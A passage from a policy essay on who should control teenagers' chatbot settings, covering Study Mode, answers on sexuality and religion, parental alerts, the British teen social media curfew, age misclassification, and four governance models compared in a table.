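In practice, the mother needs her son's cooperation for her setting to work. He cannot change it while their accounts are linked, but OpenAI explains that it only controls how new chats start in the main part of ChatGPT. It does not apply to Projects, which group related chats, or to customised versions of the chatbot. He can also unlink the accounts, though OpenAI would notify her.

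The mother is responsible for her son's education and has evidence that he took a shortcut, but he does the work and knows which parts he finds difficult. OpenAI reports promising early gains in student performance from tools like Study Mode, but that doesn't show that they help a student whose mother imposes them, especially if he spends his evening looking for a way around the setting. Children dislike being controlled this way. Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, although contented children probably write fewer reviews.

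Keeping Study Mode on, as the mother wants, may help her son learn more or may waste his time on steps he has mastered. Turning it off may save him that time or let him copy another essay. They can usually correct either mistake before the end of term. They could switch it off for a month and look at his next test, which he would take without a chatbot. It would be reasonable for his mother to decide when he is 13, but at 16 he should probably have the final say over ordinary homework, unless his school has its own rule.

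### Questions that a family does not want answered

A 15-year-old boy asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to be gay. His parents believe it is. A girl from a religious family asks whether there are good reasons to doubt that God exists.

Parents have a right to try to pass on their values, and a software company has no special authority to replace those values. But teens also have a right to information, and the company has to respond in some way when they ask for it. If the chatbot refuses to answer, a teen may conclude that the question is shameful.

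Yu and colleagues found a similar divide between parents and experts. Parents tended to want replies that fitted their household's norms, while experts preferred several perspectives and room for the young person to reflect. A reply that affirms a teen's attraction to the same gender might seem supportive to an expert and harmful to a conservative parent. Some participants also warned that contradicting parents directly could put a young person at risk. One suggested that the chatbot ask, "What does your family think?" That might help the girl if she has never discussed her doubts at home. But the boy already knows what his family thinks, and might take the question as advice to tell them.

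The study proposes letting families adjust the safeguards while respecting the teen's autonomy. In the boy's case, someone would still have to decide whether his family's choices or his autonomy comes first.

A developer can give the teens accurate information without telling them what to believe. The chatbot could explain to the boy what his parents' religion teaches, how other believers disagree, and that being gay is not an illness. It could give the girl the main arguments on both sides. Their parents would lose control over what the teens read, but could still argue with it. If the parents could block these answers, the teens might look for them in worse places, or stop asking.

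Telling the parents about the questions would be harder to justify. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* reports that, in American data from 2013 to 2015, 22.6% of sexually experienced 15-to-17-year-olds said they would not seek sexual or reproductive health care because their parents might find out. Other evidence suggests that most teens would not be deterred. MDedge's *Study parental notification laws may lead more teen pregnancies* describes a survey of 1,526 girls under 18 at American family planning clinics. About 60% said their parents knew they used the clinic. Most said that if the law required the clinic to notify their parents, they would keep using it or buy over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms. But these girls had already come to a clinic, so the survey missed those who stayed away because they were afraid.

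These figures concern medical care, and a teen might be more or less cautious about a question of faith. Older teens in Belgium wanted different degrees of confidentiality for different medical issues, according to *Late adolescents’ own and assumed parental preferences towards health-care related confidentiality*. Even so, a question about sexuality or religion is not an emergency, so telling parents has little benefit to justify the risk of exposing the teen. OpenAI does not list either subject among its reasons for notifying parents.

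### The British curfew that teens could switch off

The British government had to settle a similar conflict over social media for 16- and 17-year-olds. Under its July 2026 plan, platforms would by default block these teenagers and mute their notifications between midnight and 6am, and keep autoplay and personalised feeds off all day. The teenagers could change any of these settings themselves.

DSIT considered a compulsory curfew but decided it would take away 16- and 17-year-olds' ability to choose what worked for them. It pointed to the independence they already have in other parts of life. It also wanted to avoid a sudden change at 16, when the social media ban would stop applying to them. DSIT chose shorter hours than the 9pm to 7am curfew it had trialled because older teens go to bed later. This approach is close to the Convention's idea of evolving capacities, since under-16s face a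 ban, 16- and 17-year-olds get a recommended curfew they can reject, and adults have neither.

The government's plans gave teenagers less choice over chatbots. Breaks would be compulsory for everyone under 18, so a 17-year-old could choose to scroll through videos until 3am but couldn't skip a break while practising French with a chatbot. DSIT called emotional attachment to chatbots a "novel harm". That may justify caution, but it doesn't explain why a 17-year-old can judge the risks of late-night scrolling for herself but not the risks of using a chatbot without breaks.

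DSIT also argued that a compulsory curfew might be unnecessary because people tend to keep default settings. It cited an experiment in which 95% of adults, 16- and 17-year-olds, and 13-to-15-year-olds kept them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about autonomy, because if almost everyone keeps the curfew, few teens will use the freedom that justified making it optional. If many switch it off, the curfew will protect fewer of them than the government hopes.

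### How much choice a default leaves

In the experiment reported in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), Ofcom asked 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 to scroll through a mock social media feed. After the sixth post, a message invited them to review their settings for location sharing, suggested connections and direct messages. Ofcom had set all of these to the most protective option. About three-quarters of participants looked at the settings, and 92% of that group left them all unchanged. The 95% figure also includes people who never looked.

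A curfew is a harder test because it has a real drawback for a 17-year-old who wants to answer a friend at half past midnight. The mock platform had no messaging, so participants gave up nothing by blocking messages from strangers. Ofcom itself warned that a simulation can't reproduce pressure from friends or real personal stakes.

The experiment also had no group that started with the protections off, so it can't show how many people would have chosen them anyway. An earlier trial, Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online*, can show this for one setting, which reduced harmful content. In that trial, 69% of children kept the setting when Ofcom had already selected it, and 51% chose it when Ofcom had not. Roughly, half the children wanted the protection regardless, 18% had it only because it was the default, and 31% turned it down. This suggests that children with a firm preference could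 act on it, and that the default mostly affected those who didn't mind or didn't notice.

Keeping a setting is also weak evidence of agreeing with it. In the newer experiment, only 45% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who changed nothing correctly understood the settings, compared with 55% of those who changed something. A platform could make the choice more real by explaining the curfew in plain words and asking each teen, after a few weeks, whether to keep it. When Ofcom asked 16- and 17-year-olds directly, 72% supported protective defaults that users could change, and 64% supported fixed settings for under-18s. Most would apparently accept either, though they liked having the choice.

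A protection that most teens leave on can still fail if the few who opt out are the ones it is meant for. If 95% of teens left eating disorder alerts on, the other 5% might include many of the girls who were hiding an eating disorder. The British approach is therefore much better suited to Study Mode or a chatbot's tone than to alerts about serious illness. OpenAI's alerts already have this weakness, because a teen can stop them by unlinking her account.

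### When there is no safe parent to tell

So far the parents in these cases have meant well, even when they were wrong. Suppose instead that the girl with the eating disorder has a father who hits her, and his account is linked to hers. A notification could lead to a beating, and he would also be notified if she unlinked the account. Some respondents to the British consultation raised a related concern that restricting virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online, could disproportionately harm LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse. DSIT decided not to ban the networks or put an age limit on them.

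Other teens have no linked adult to notify. A boy in foster care may have no adult willing to link an account, and many ordinary parents never link one. Torney and Radesky say experience with social media shows that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teen's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

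OpenAI offers adults a feature that would help some of these teens. Trusted Contact lets an adult choose one person for the company to notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A teen's alerts go only to the linked parent or guardian. OpenAI could also let teens name an aunt, a school nurse or a youth worker, and reviewers could contact that person instead if the conversation suggested that the parent was dangerous. A teen might pick someone who would keep quiet, so the company would have to check that the contact was a responsible adult. It would also need a plan for teens who could not name anyone, probably involving a crisis service or child protection authorities.

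Parents who object to being bypassed deserve an answer. Most parents are not abusive, and a teen may call her father hostile because he took her phone away. Reviewers who have seen only a few messages will sometimes misjudge a family. If a teen has an illness that could kill her, it would be reasonable to tell the parent unless there are specific signs of danger at home. If she asks about being gay, the company doesn't have to judge the family as long as it tells nobody.

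### What happens when the system gets the age wrong

Every rule that depends on age will sometimes apply to the wrong person. If ChatGPT mistakes a 19-year-old for a minor, he loses some features until he proves his age, and the correction can then take up to an hour. This is usually only a nuisance, but he may not want to prove his identity to a company just to ask about his health.

The opposite mistake, classifying a minor as an adult, can be more serious. When the system classifies a linked teen as having turned 18, it removes the parental controls and stops the safety notifications, and OpenAI tells both the user and the parent. If the system is wrong about the girl with the eating disorder, she can restore the protections by verifying her age, but she has an obvious reason not to.

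Children also lie about their age. DSIT cites a 2026 survey by Internet Matters, an online safety charity, in which 32% of children admitted getting around age checks, most commonly by entering a false birth date or borrowing someone else's account. A single rule for everyone under 18 needs only one age boundary. If teens gain new choices at 16, the system must also tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, who may look and write alike. Developers can limit the harm from age errors by making the change at each birthday small. A one-year error then has little effect on a chatbot's tone, and teens gain little by lying.

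### Four ways to divide the authority

A developer or government could apply one protective rule to all minors, let parents choose, or set defaults that teens may change as they get older. It could also set up a joint body of teens, parents, clinicians and company staff to write the rules, and require it to publish its reasons. The table compares how well each option would handle the four cases.

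| Case | One protective rule | Parents choose | Defaults teens may change with age | Joint body with published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Fairly good, if it allows for dangerous parents | Good with a caring parent; bad with an absent or violent one | Bad, because a teen who is hiding an illness can opt out | Good for setting the threshold; too slow for an individual emergency |
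| Friend-like chatbot | Safe for younger teens; too rigid for many 17-year-olds | Fits the family, but may overlook the teen's loneliness | Fairly good, within fixed limits | Good, because it can revise the rule as evidence appears |
| Study Mode | Bad, because students differ so much | Good at 13, weaker at 17 | Good from about 16 | More effort than the problem deserves |
| Sexuality or religion | Good if it guarantees accurate answers; bad if it blocks the subject | Bad for a teen whose parents reject the answer | Fairly good, but younger teens depend on the starting setting | Good, if it protects unpopular minorities |

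Of the four approaches, only a single rule reliably protects a child whose parents do nothing. It is also the easiest to check, since an outsider can test whether the chatbot follows it. But its quality depends entirely on who writes it, because a single rule could guarantee the boy an honest answer about being gay or deny one to every teen in the country.

Parental choice works best where families reasonably differ and a mistake does little damage, and worst when the dispute is about the parents themselves. Defaults that loosen with age handle many ordinary disputes well and give teens practice making decisions before they turn 18. But a company can make a setting hard to find and then use the excuse that teens chose to keep it.

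The joint body would be most useful where people disagree about values and the evidence is thin. For example, it might decide that a chatbot may be warm but may not claim to miss anyone. If the body had to publish its reasons, a lonely teen who wanted to hear that the chatbot missed her could read why this wasn't allowed, and a researcher could point out that a later study had disproved one of the reasons. The body should probably explain the threshold for alerts without listing the exact phrases that trigger a review, because teens would learn to avoid them.

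The company might still choose agreeable members for such a body or ignore their advice. An independent organisation could appoint the members instead, and the company could agree in advance to follow their decisions unless it published a specific safety or legal reason for refusing. A majority of parents and teens could also vote to keep the boy from getting an answer, but a safety minimum that protects accurate information would prevent that. OpenAI's reviewers would still have to decide, perhaps within the hour, whether to contact the girl's mother, and the body could only examine afterwards whether they had been right.
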